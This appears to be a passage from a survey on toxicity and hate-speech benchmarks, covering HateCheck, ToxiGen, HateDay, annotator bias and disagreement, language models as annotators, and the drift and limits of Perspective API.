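Perspective could distinguish hateful swearing from harmless swearing, but it labelled most objections to hate as hateful. An ordinary test score would not reveal this pattern. HateCheck's overall score is not much use either, because about 69 per cent of its cases are hateful. A program that called everything hateful would get 69 per cent right, more than the two research classifiers the team tested, which got 63 and 60 per cent.

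Some individual results rest on very little material. The test of reclaimed slurs has 81 cases built on five words, and Perspective got every case wrong for three of those words. Different words could have produced a very different percentage.

The annotators agreed almost perfectly, and no case seemed unrealistic to more than one of them. HateCheck therefore seems to avoid the worst of the unnatural text found in stereotype benchmarks. But agreement was high partly because Röttger and colleagues left out anything contested, such as humour, since whether a joke is hateful depends on people's values. The cases are also short, averaging only nine words. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a detector lacks a particular weakness, much as the Winogender paper warned that its test could not prove a system unbiased.

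Translation removes some of the most informative tests. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but drops the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

### Machine-written statements: ToxiGen

Much hate speech contains no slurs or swearing, so keyword searches tend to miss it. Texts from the web mention minorities mostly in hateful contexts. In one widely used dataset, over 93 per cent of mentions of Jewish people were toxic. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tried to solve both problems by having GPT-3 write equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups.

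1. They collected hateful sentences about each group from hate forums and Reddit, and harmless ones from blogs and news articles. To get more, they passed these to GPT-3 and picked the best results by hand.
2. They put five random sentences of one kind into a list and let GPT-3 write the next item.
3. They gave the new statement the label of its list, so a statement that followed five toxic sentences counted as toxic.
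4. For about 14,000 of the 274,186 statements, they also steered GPT-3 towards text that would mislead a toxicity classifier.

In the last step, they ranked each possible next word w by a combination of two probabilities:

score(w) = 0.5 × log P_GPT-3(w | text so far) + 0.5 × log P_classifier(wrong label | text so far and w)

The first term keeps the sentence fluent. After a list of hateful sentences, the second term favours words that lead the classifier to label the text harmless.

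Only 1.8 per cent of the finished statements contain profanity or slurs. The weak point is the third step, because GPT-3 can follow five hateful sentences with a mild one. Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate 8,960 statements. Of the ordinary statements labelled toxic, the raters considered only 58 per cent toxic. They agreed with 90 per cent of the harmless labels. If these rates hold throughout the dataset, and half of its labels are toxic, then about a quarter of the labels are wrong:

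(42% + 10%) / 2 = 26%

The steered statements did slightly better, at 67 and 93 per cent. But in a smaller test that used the same prompts for both methods, only 40 per cent of the steered statements labelled toxic were toxic, compared with 68 per cent of the ordinary ones. When a classifier rates text as harmless, the text may actually be harmless.

The paper's abstract reports that raters labelled 94.5 per cent of toxic examples as hate speech. This figure sounds much better because it covers only statements that the raters themselves considered toxic, so it does not measure the accuracy of the original labels. Raters also make mistakes, and they did not flag a message of thanks to MGTOW as toxic, probably because they did not know that it is a misogynistic movement.

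In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) combined five datasets, found ToxiGen's labels "particularly noisy", and had students relabel a sample of the combined data. GPT-3 had written 40 per cent of the test texts, and the systems they tested were 20 per cent more accurate on those than on the human-written ones. Yet people had mistaken about 90 per cent of a sample of ToxiGen's statements for human writing. Generated text can therefore look natural to readers and still be an easier test than real posts, though the human texts also differed in source and subject, which may explain some of the gap.

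ToxiGen's group labels are uncertain as well. At least one rater saw a reference to the intended group in only 70 per cent of the ordinary statements. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023), which used the human-rated statements to test language models, kept only those on which all raters agreed about the group, reducing about 10,000 sentences to 6,541. Stereotype benchmarks have the same problem when they use a name such as "Julius" to indicate race. ToxiGen takes the group from the prompt used to generate each sentence, so someone who sees only the sentence cannot check the label against the prompt.

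### A random day on Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled tweets at random for *HateDay*, although this meant labelling many tweets to find relatively few hateful ones. They took all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022 and drew 20,000 in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7 per cent were hateful.

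The team tested Perspective's identity-attack score, other public detectors and two small language models, all as of August 2024. They measured average precision, a detector's precision averaged over the range from catching very little of the hate to catching all of it. Across detectors and languages, average precision was 87.2 per cent on HateCheck, 40 per cent on academic datasets and 9.4 per cent on the random tweets. Perspective's results varied widely by language.

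| Language | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| German | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| Indonesian | not covered | 65.5% | 11.1% |

Part of the fall occurs because precision is low when harmful texts are rare, as with Civil Comments. Suppose that a detector is equally good at telling hate from other text in two samples, catching 80 per cent of hateful texts and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others in each. Among 10,000 texts of which 4,000 are hateful, it flags 3,200 hateful texts and 300 others, so its precision is 91 per cent. Among 10,000 tweets of which 70 are hateful, it flags 56 hateful tweets and about 497 others, so its precision is 10 per cent.

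The rarity of hate only partly explains the detectors' errors. About a third of the 50 tweets that the best detector for each language or country rated most hateful were offensive but not hateful. Tonneau and colleagues also calculated that human moderators who read the highest-scoring 1 per cent of a day's tweets would find only 20 to 40 per cent of the hate in most languages and countries. To find more than 80 per cent, they would have to read at least 10 per cent of the tweets, or 5.1 million English tweets a day.

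Another cause is that academic datasets cover different kinds of hate from those in real tweets. Political hate was more common in the random tweets than in the datasets for two thirds of the languages and countries, and made up 66 per cent of the hate in German. Detectors did better where the datasets' targets resembled those of real hate (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with performance. This evidence is suggestive at best, since there were only twelve samples and hate was also most common in India, where detectors did particularly well.

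Some of this mismatch comes from different definitions of hate. Tonneau and colleagues count "Greens are vermin" as hateful, but HateCheck treats "Death to all capitalists" as not hateful because its definition does not protect political or economic groups. A detector that follows HateCheck's definition perfectly will therefore miss much of the hate labelled in the German tweets, and better sampling cannot fix that.

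Surveys of stereotype benchmarks found little analysis of which stereotypes the benchmarks cover, and found that their items mostly reflect the United States. Toxicity datasets have the same faults. Most English hate-speech datasets come from the United States, and Hartvigsen and colleagues chose ToxiGen's 13 groups from an American perspective. None of those groups is defined by caste, a basis for hatred that Tonneau and colleagues found only in India. On Nigerian tweets, a detector trained on Nigerian data had an average precision of 30.9 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for Perspective. That comparison somewhat favours the local detector, because its training labels followed some of the same instructions as the test labels.

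HateDay covers only text from one platform on one day, and its Kenyan sample contains just 31 hateful tweets. The language models tested on it were small even for 2024, so we can't infer from the results how well today's best models would do.

### Missing conversation

Even a random sample usually separates posts from their conversations. Pérez (2023) describes this focus on isolated messages as a limitation of hate-speech detection. Tonneau and colleagues examined the tweets in HateDay that were labelled neutral but that detectors rated most hateful. They found many replies that might well have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the tweet being answered.

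A benchmark score does not reveal errors caused by missing context. If the annotator and the detector both label a reply harmless without the conversation, the benchmark counts the detector as correct. To find the error, researchers have to label the same comments with and without the conversation. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found a higher proportion of toxic labels with context, but a change in the proportion can hide much larger changes in individual labels. If 10 of 100 comments are toxic without context and 12 with it, two labels may have changed, or all ten toxic comments may have become harmless while twelve others became toxic. A detector's score would hardly change in the first case and would fall sharply in the second, so such studies need to report how many labels change in each direction.

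Showing annotators the thread does not supply all the missing context. Fortuna and colleagues point out that people also draw on what they know about a group's history and the stereotypes about it. Information about the speaker can help annotators recognise a reclaimed slur, but Garg and colleagues warn that it can also trigger their prejudices.

Annotators can still disagree when they have context. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxicity in context, annotators gave identical answers for between 34 and 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. Agreement rose to at least 72 per cent on every question after they corrected errors and counted different answers as agreement if they accepted them as equally right. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of the comment.

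### Diagnosing a fault and estimating how often it occurs

Researchers can use controlled items such as HateCheck's to identify a specific fault, but not to measure how much it matters in practice. Perspective wrongly flagged 84 per cent of the cases that quoted hate to condemn it. At that rate, if 5 in 10,000 posts on a platform are of this kind, the fault affects about 4 posts in 10,000, and if 50 are, it affects about 42. HateCheck can't be used to estimate how common these posts are, because its designers decided how many such cases to include.

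A natural sample can provide the missing frequency, but at the lower rate 20,000 tweets would contain only about ten posts that quote hate to condemn it, too few to measure how well a detector handles them. Larger samples are expensive. At HateDay's average rate, researchers would have to label about 143,000 random tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones.

The same applies to prompts for language models. RealToxicityPrompts deliberately balances mild and abusive openings, which makes it useful for comparing how models respond to each. Estimating how often a chatbot's users see toxic text would require a random sample of their conversations.

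## Human labels: whose judgement becomes the standard

A toxicity benchmark needs labels as well as texts, and most labels come from people. Researchers usually collect them in four steps:

1. They recruit annotators, often crowd-workers. Fortuna and colleagues complain that researchers pay little attention to the workers' expertise or background.
2. They write instructions, which may define toxicity in detail or leave it to the annotators.
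3. Several annotators rate each text, often without knowing who wrote it or what it replied to.
4. The researchers merge the ratings into one label, typically by majority vote.

Many bias papers do not state which behaviour they consider harmful. The designers of a toxicity benchmark can leave this open too, but the labels will still reflect what most of the annotators considered harmful. Their agreement does not make that view correct. Fortuna and colleagues imagine three annotators who agree perfectly, but only because they all prefer cats to dogs.

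### Dialect and offensiveness

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined Davidson and colleagues' set of about 25,000 tweets and Founta and colleagues' (2018) set of 100,000, both labelled by crowd-workers. A program estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African-American English. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first set and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

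The annotators associated the dialect with rudeness much more than with hatred. The dialect's correlation with "hate speech" was slightly negative in the first set (−0.06). In the second set, its correlation with "hateful" was 0.14, and this fell to 0.05 when the team left out tweets with a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

These correlations do not prove that the labels are wrong. Neither set is a random sample, and Davidson and colleagues' keyword search may have found more swearing in one dialect than in another. An experiment avoids this problem by comparing ratings of the same tweets.

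Sap and colleagues showed 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowd-workers. One of the tweets was "I swear I saw his ass yesterday", which in African-American English just means that the writer saw him. The first group saw only the tweets, the second also saw a program's estimate of each tweet's dialect, and the third was also told the author's likely race. For each tweet, five workers in each group said whether it offended them and whether it could offend anyone. The table gives the share who answered yes for tweets in African-American English.

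| What the workers saw | Could offend anyone | Offends the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The team also averaged the answers, counting "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The average for offending anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with information about either dialect or race. For the workers' own reactions, only the fall from 0.33 to 0.25 in the race group was statistically significant, so information about dialect had no clear effect on what offended the workers themselves.

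The workers with extra information also read a note explaining that certain words are harmless in African-American English or when Black people use them. Some may simply have followed this hint, and Sap and colleagues add that others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that a few lines of instructions can change a benchmark's labels considerably, but it therefore doesn't show that workers had failed to recognise the dialect.

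### Annotators' beliefs

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, investigated who gives which ratings. In their first study, 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African-American English, and five were anti-Black but contained no swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". The participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a set that measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

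The table shows correlations between participants' attitudes and their average ratings. A dash means that the correlation was not significant.

| Attitude | Anti-Black posts rated racist | Dialect posts rated racist | Vulgar posts rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
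| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Squaring the correlation between an attitude and the ratings gives the share of the variation in ratings associated with that attitude. For racist beliefs, this share is about a third for the anti-Black posts but less than 1 per cent for the dialect posts. The paper's abstract mentions both findings in one sentence, although the evidence is far stronger for the anti-Black posts. No attitude correlated significantly with how offensive people found the dialect posts.

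The participants' own race mattered less than their beliefs. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants rated them 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly on the dialect posts, which Sap and colleagues had not expected. Hiring more Black annotators might therefore barely change the labels on dialect posts, unless the researchers also choose people who know the dialect well.

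The second study, with 173 participants and 571 posts, was more like the labelling of a real dataset. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist (regression coefficient β = −0.19, not directly comparable with the correlations above). Conservatives rated posts in African-American English as more offensive (β = 0.14) and more racist (β = 0.21). Many of these posts contained vulgar words, so some participants may have objected to the swearing rather than the dialect.

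Members of a targeted group may see more or less harm than outsiders do, depending on the group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than group members to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. A benchmark labelled only by outsiders could therefore understate harm to one group and overstate it for another.

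### Correcting the labels or the model

Developers who distrust their labels can change them or train a model in a way that discourages it from learning unwanted patterns. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on Founta and colleagues' tweets.

One debiasing method trained the classifier together with a simple model that saw only the estimated dialect, to make the classifier rely on other features. Another trained the classifier only on the third of the tweets that were hardest to classify. To change the labels, the team took tweets in African-American English that annotators had labelled toxic and had GPT-3 rewrite them in the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier rated the new version harmless, the team relabelled the original tweet as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or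 12 per cent.

| Training | Harmless dialect tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Changing the labels worked best, but only by one percentage point in the first column. That column also depends on the original labels of the test tweets, which may contain the same bias. The comparison between Black and white authors is better evidence because it doesn't use those labels. The classifier trained on the original labels flagged tweets by Black authors 1.74 times as often as tweets by white authors, and changing the labels reduced this ratio to 1.53. For this comparison, Zhou and colleagues assume that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

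Zhou and colleagues describe the method as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African-American English. When three of them checked 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with 84 per cent on average. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 changes would be wrong. The method also imposes its own standard for swearing. GPT-3 often removed swear words, turning "fuck with this" into "like this", so the new labels treat such swearing as harmless. That is sensible for hate speech, but some people would still find the original tweet rude. Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect as annotators.

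### Recording opinions or applying a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, ask dataset designers to choose between two kinds of annotation. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask annotators for their own views and preserve their disagreements, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, researchers write down one view in detail and ask every annotator to apply it. A sociologist studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company that wants to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation.

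To compare descriptive and prescriptive labelling, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset as hateful or not. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The prescriptive group got detailed guidelines and said whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question with only a short definition.

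| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive question, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ (kappa) corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. In the descriptive group, chance agreement was about 67 per cent because most answers fell into one category. The score was therefore (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674) ≈ 0.20, which is very low even though the annotators agreed on almost three quarters of the answers.

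The control group is the most relevant to existing benchmarks, because many toxicity datasets give annotators a definition of only a sentence or two. The experiment suggests that annotators with so little guidance mostly apply their own views, so researchers may think they have enforced a definition when they have collected opinions. Röttger and colleagues consider this the worst outcome, because such labels represent neither a clear rule nor the views of a known population.

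Descriptive labels represent a population only if enough of its members take part, which may require dozens or hundreds of annotators per text. The first study in *Annotators with Attitudes* had 641 participants but covered only 15 posts. Prescriptive guidelines never cover every case, and annotators need time and training to use them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes that agreement on German hate speech is often low even with detailed guidelines, so the κ of 0.78 may be hard to reproduce on other texts.

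Even when annotators agree, they may be applying a bad rule, such as counting every swear word as hateful. But if the rule is written down, readers can examine it and object, which they can't do when 20 crowd-workers each apply a private standard.

### What a majority vote removes

Suppose five annotators all call comment A toxic, but only three of them call comment B toxic. A majority vote labels both comments toxic. In a test against these labels, detector X flags both comments and detector Y flags only A.

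| Score | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority label | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Agreement with individual votes | 8 of 10 (80%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

Y scores half as high as X against the majority labels, but the gap is much smaller against individual votes, because two of the five annotators gave B the same label as Y did. The score based on individual votes cannot exceed 80 per cent here, since a yes-or-no answer can't match annotators on both sides of a split. Reporting this maximum lets readers see how much of a detector's shortfall comes from disagreement among the annotators.

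A soft label keeps even more information by recording the share of annotators who voted toxic, here 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B. A detector that gives B a probability of 0.6 matches the annotators exactly. One that gives it 1.0 has a squared error of (1.0 − 0.6)² = 0.16, although both are correct under the majority label.

The majority label for B is also unreliable. If 60 per cent of a large population would call B toxic, about 32 per cent of randomly chosen five-person panels would still vote non-toxic, so another team could follow the same procedure and get the opposite label.

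Split votes are common. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) counted them in four datasets with four- or five-point rating scales. In one with an average of 5.5 ratings per tweet, all annotators gave the same rating to only 2 per cent of tweets. For 63 per cent, no more than half of the annotators chose the same rating. In a set of tweets rated for violence, 36 per cent of the ratings were unanimous. These figures exaggerate serious disagreement, because a 3 and a 4 count as different answers, but they show how much disagreement a single label can leave out.

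Researchers can lose this information even when a dataset preserves it, as Duchêne and colleagues did when they reduced the votes in Civil Comments to a yes or no. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) counts any graded rating above zero as toxic. A rating of "slightly toxic" then counts the same as the highest rating, so the cut-off determines how strict the benchmark is.

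### Disagreement as information or as error

One side of the debate treats disagreement among raters as evidence about toxicity itself. If people with different beliefs reliably give different ratings, a single correct label may not exist, and a majority vote discards the views of smaller groups. Disagreement also varies with the subject. Röttger and colleagues cite a survey across eight countries in which people differed widely about the harm of sexually explicit language but agreed that support for mass murder was very harmful. A benchmark that keeps each rater's vote can distinguish contested cases from clear ones.

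Annotators make mistakes. In *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022) used a database of terms about gender and sexuality to check about 19,000 online comments from Jigsaw's data. They found 575 comments (3 per cent) that contained relevant terms but that annotators had not linked to gender or sexuality groups. None of the ten annotators who read a comment about gender dysphoria, the distress that many transgender people experience, connected it with LGBT people.

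This is evidence of missing knowledge about which groups a comment mentions, not about whether the comment is toxic. The database is also sometimes wrong. Reyero Lobo and colleagues list "Most liberals are white hon" as containing a reference the annotators missed, because "hon" can be a transphobic slur. Here it is probably short for "honey", so the annotators were probably right.

Both sides can be right about different texts. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) lists missing context, slang and personal beliefs among the causes of disagreement. Researchers can supply the context and explain the slang, but when annotators' beliefs differ, training them to give the same ratings requires a normative choice about which belief the benchmark should adopt.

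Votes alone rarely show why annotators disagree. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that descriptive annotation makes errors hard to distinguish from sincere differences, because there is no correct label to compare them with. Asking annotators for their reasons can help. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists a dataset for a language task other than toxicity detection in which people also judge whether the explanations given for labels are valid. The survey also lists toxicity datasets that include details about their annotators. One Indonesian dataset includes their religion, disability and presidential vote, so its users can calculate separate labels for different groups.

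Treating most disagreement between annotators as a fault in the rules, or in how people applied them, makes sense when a benchmark tests compliance with a written policy. But removing disagreement makes the result less accurate if the benchmark claims to measure what people find toxic.

### Language models as annotators

Many researchers now use language models to label texts because models are cheap and fast. But the labels are not neutral, and studies disagree about whose views they match. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which models agreed most with white and female annotators, another that used the same dataset and found no such match with women, and a third in which models agreed most with Asian Americans.

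One study compared ratings from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now out of date, with about 220,000 human ratings from five datasets. The only difference that appeared in all five was that the models' ratings correlated more closely with those of white annotators than with those of Black annotators. For GPT-4o mini, the correlations were 0.80 with white annotators and 0.72 with Black annotators in one dataset, and 0.67 and 0.42 in another. Part of the gap may be statistical noise, because Black annotators gave only 4 to 13 per cent of the ratings in four of the datasets. Averages of fewer ratings are less precise, which lowers their correlation with the models' ratings.

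An annotator's race and gender explained very little of whether a model gave the same rating as that annotator (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). Adding the difficulty of the text, the annotator's sensitivity and agreement within the annotator's group raised this to 0.213. But these added factors come from the same ratings they are used to explain, so part of the increase is due to how they were calculated.

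Lai and colleagues tested four small open models and reported that they were least similar to young men from sub-Saharan Africa. This evidence is weak because they measured similarity using only cases in which a model chose a label that no human had chosen, and because the difference was small. In most comparisons, about 36 of the 169 men were among the quarter of annotators most similar to the model, compared with 42 expected by chance.

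Researchers have tried to get more varied labels by telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, compared descriptions of gender, race and age with irrelevant details such as a house number or star sign. Unlike some earlier studies, they found that the demographic details had notable effects. But Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, found that models used only some of the details and tended towards an average view, which makes ten such personas a poor substitute for ten people.

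*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they disagree with humans mostly about texts that also divide humans. It concludes that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or instructions. This is reassuring about clear cases, but when humans are divided over a text, a model's single label still matches only one group's judgement. If the model's labels regularly match the same group, that group's judgement becomes the benchmark's standard.

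Models may be more useful for predicting what a group thinks on average. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models and people to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the estimates with actual ratings of 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 members of each group. One model's estimate of women's judgements was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

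This sounds more impressive than it is, because so few ratings give a poor estimate. If a share p of a group would call a comment toxic, the expected squared error of an average of k votes is

p(1 − p) / k

With p = 0.6 and four votes, the expected squared error is 0.24 / 4 = 0.06, so the typical error is about 24 percentage points. A model could miss by that much every time and still do as well as the four women. The comparison is therefore evidence against relying on three to five human ratings in benchmarks at least as much as it is evidence for the model's accuracy.

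The models made larger errors for smaller and more specific groups. People were also better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Letting a model reason before answering sometimes made its estimates worse. Amin and colleagues found that the model tended to apply a general standard of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would object, in effect switching from descriptive to prescriptive annotation. They recommend regular human checks, because a model that consistently misjudges a group can repeat the same mistake across a whole dataset.

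## Automatic toxicity scorers and models trained against them

RealToxicityPrompts has about 100,000 prompts and calls for 25 continuations of each, or about 2.5 million texts per model. Few teams could pay people to read them all, so researchers train a classifier on human labels and use it to score unlabeled text. The classifier reproduces the annotators' idea of toxicity, including their biases, and makes errors of its own.

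For nearly a decade, many researchers relied on Perspective API. Jigsaw says in the API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will run the service until 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool. The closure prompted Hartmann and colleagues to review what researchers had used the API for and what problems that reliance had caused them.

### What researchers measured with Perspective

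Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers, followed citations from datasets, and found 241 papers that had used or studied Perspective.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing it against labelled data, usually beside other detectors | 83 |
| Grading the output of language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering text for training language models | 29 |
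| Criticising the tool itself | 18 |

One team member sorted the papers by hand. A language model then repeated the sorting, and its results matched on the type of use for 80 per cent of the papers. The team rechecked every disagreement, but individual categories still depend somewhat on judgement. In 140 of the papers, researchers used Perspective to produce or shape a result, so errors in its scores carried over into their findings.

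Hartmann and colleagues describe three patterns of use but do not count how many papers follow each. Some researchers use the toxicity score to study toxicity, which is what Jigsaw built it for. For example, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) scored posts on X from the 2024 US presidential election to find out whether partisans are toxic among themselves or mainly towards their opponents.

Other researchers acknowledge that they use a score as a proxy for something else. Tonneau and colleagues used Perspective's identity-attack score to look for hate speech because it came closest to their definition. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) treats toxicity as a proxy for incivility and suggests that future research measure incivility directly.

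Hartmann and colleagues object most to papers that study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of a language model but measure toxicity, without mentioning the difference. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) calls Perspective "widely acknowledged for its efficacy in identifying hate speech", although the paper uses it to measure toxicity. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) is more careful because it states its assumption, which lets readers dispute it. It uses Detoxify to find uncivil posts by US legislators, and argues that a classifier based on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity should recognise incivility because both involve rudeness.

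*Quantifying the Spread of Online Incivility in Brazilian Politics* (Zhang, Amsler and colleagues, 2025) divides political incivility into impoliteness, violent rhetoric, hate speech and stereotyping, and threats to democratic institutions. A polite tweet asking the army to annul an election would belong in the last category, but a measure of rudeness would miss it. Bias researchers similarly missed stereotypes that sound like compliments when they used sentiment to measure harm.

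In 2025, Gervais, Dye and Chin tested Perspective's scores as a substitute for human coding of political incivility in congressional tweets. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

F1 tends to be low when a category is rare, so part of this result may be due to the sample. A threshold of zero flags every tweet. If a share p of the tweets is uncivil, the F1 at that threshold is

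F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This cannot exceed the best F1 of 0.33, so at most about 20 per cent of the tweets were uncivil.

*The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) had crowd-workers label random tweets using Perspective's own definition of toxicity, and tuned the threshold on these labels, which gave an F1 of 0.63 and an accuracy of 0.82. The F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.33 come from different samples, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the change of construct. Still, a score that matches people's judgements of toxicity moderately well may match their judgements of incivility poorly.

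### Short texts and unknown annotators

Perspective scores a short text for toxicity and narrower attributes such as insult and threat, without information about the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation.

Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Talas and Hutchings that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. The limit doesn't affect 20-token continuations, but if a chatbot wrote a 3,000-character answer that turned abusive after the first paragraph, the abuse might not affect its score.

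Very short texts cause other errors. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, note that 20 tokens may give too little context to judge toxicity. Stopping after a fixed number of tokens can also cut a word short, and if the remaining part is "ass", the classifier may label the text toxic. In their tests, Perspective's scores tended to match human ratings better on longer continuations.

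Jigsaw published part of its instructions for annotators, but not who the annotators were or where all the texts came from, so researchers can measure a disparity but can't explain it. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) found that Perspective gives German text much higher scores than text in other languages. On average, a moderator who relied on it would act against four times as many tweets and users when scoring the German text as when scoring its English translation. Perspective seems to score Hindi too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. The annotators, their instructions or the choice of training texts could all be responsible for these differences.

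### The same texts with new scores

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and did not announce every change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring the texts of RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023.

| | Published scores (2020) | New scores (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that count as toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
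| Prompts that count as non-toxic | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of a prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

Pozzobon and colleagues report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 per cent, though the counts in their table give 46 per cent. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. Gehman and colleagues had drawn equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the scale, but by 2023 almost half were in the lowest quarter.

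The team then examined HELM, a public benchmark that uses these prompts to compare language models. HELM's organisers scored each model's continuations when they added the model, so they used different versions of Perspective for different models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models in April 2023, the share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1 per cent.

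After the rescoring, the models in 17th and 34th place differed by only 1.8 percentage points in their share of toxic continuations, so a slight change in the scorer could move a model many places. The least toxic models barely changed rank. The rescoring therefore casts more doubt on exact ranks than on the difference between the least toxic models and the rest.

Another error comes from scoring new continuations with a newer version of the scorer while keeping the 2020 labels for the prompts, as researchers often do. The prompts labelled toxic then include thousands that the newer version would label non-toxic, and these presumably lead to milder continuations. When Pozzobon and colleagues relabelled the prompts as well, the models' measured toxicity rose, especially after toxic prompts.

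Changes to Perspective can also distort comparisons between methods of reducing toxicity. The usual measure takes the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt and averages it over all prompts. For UDDIA, a method published only a few months before the rescoring, this average fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent. A new method that scored 28 per cent on the later version of Perspective would look about 5 points better than UDDIA's published figure, but it would be about 4 points worse than UDDIA on the same version.

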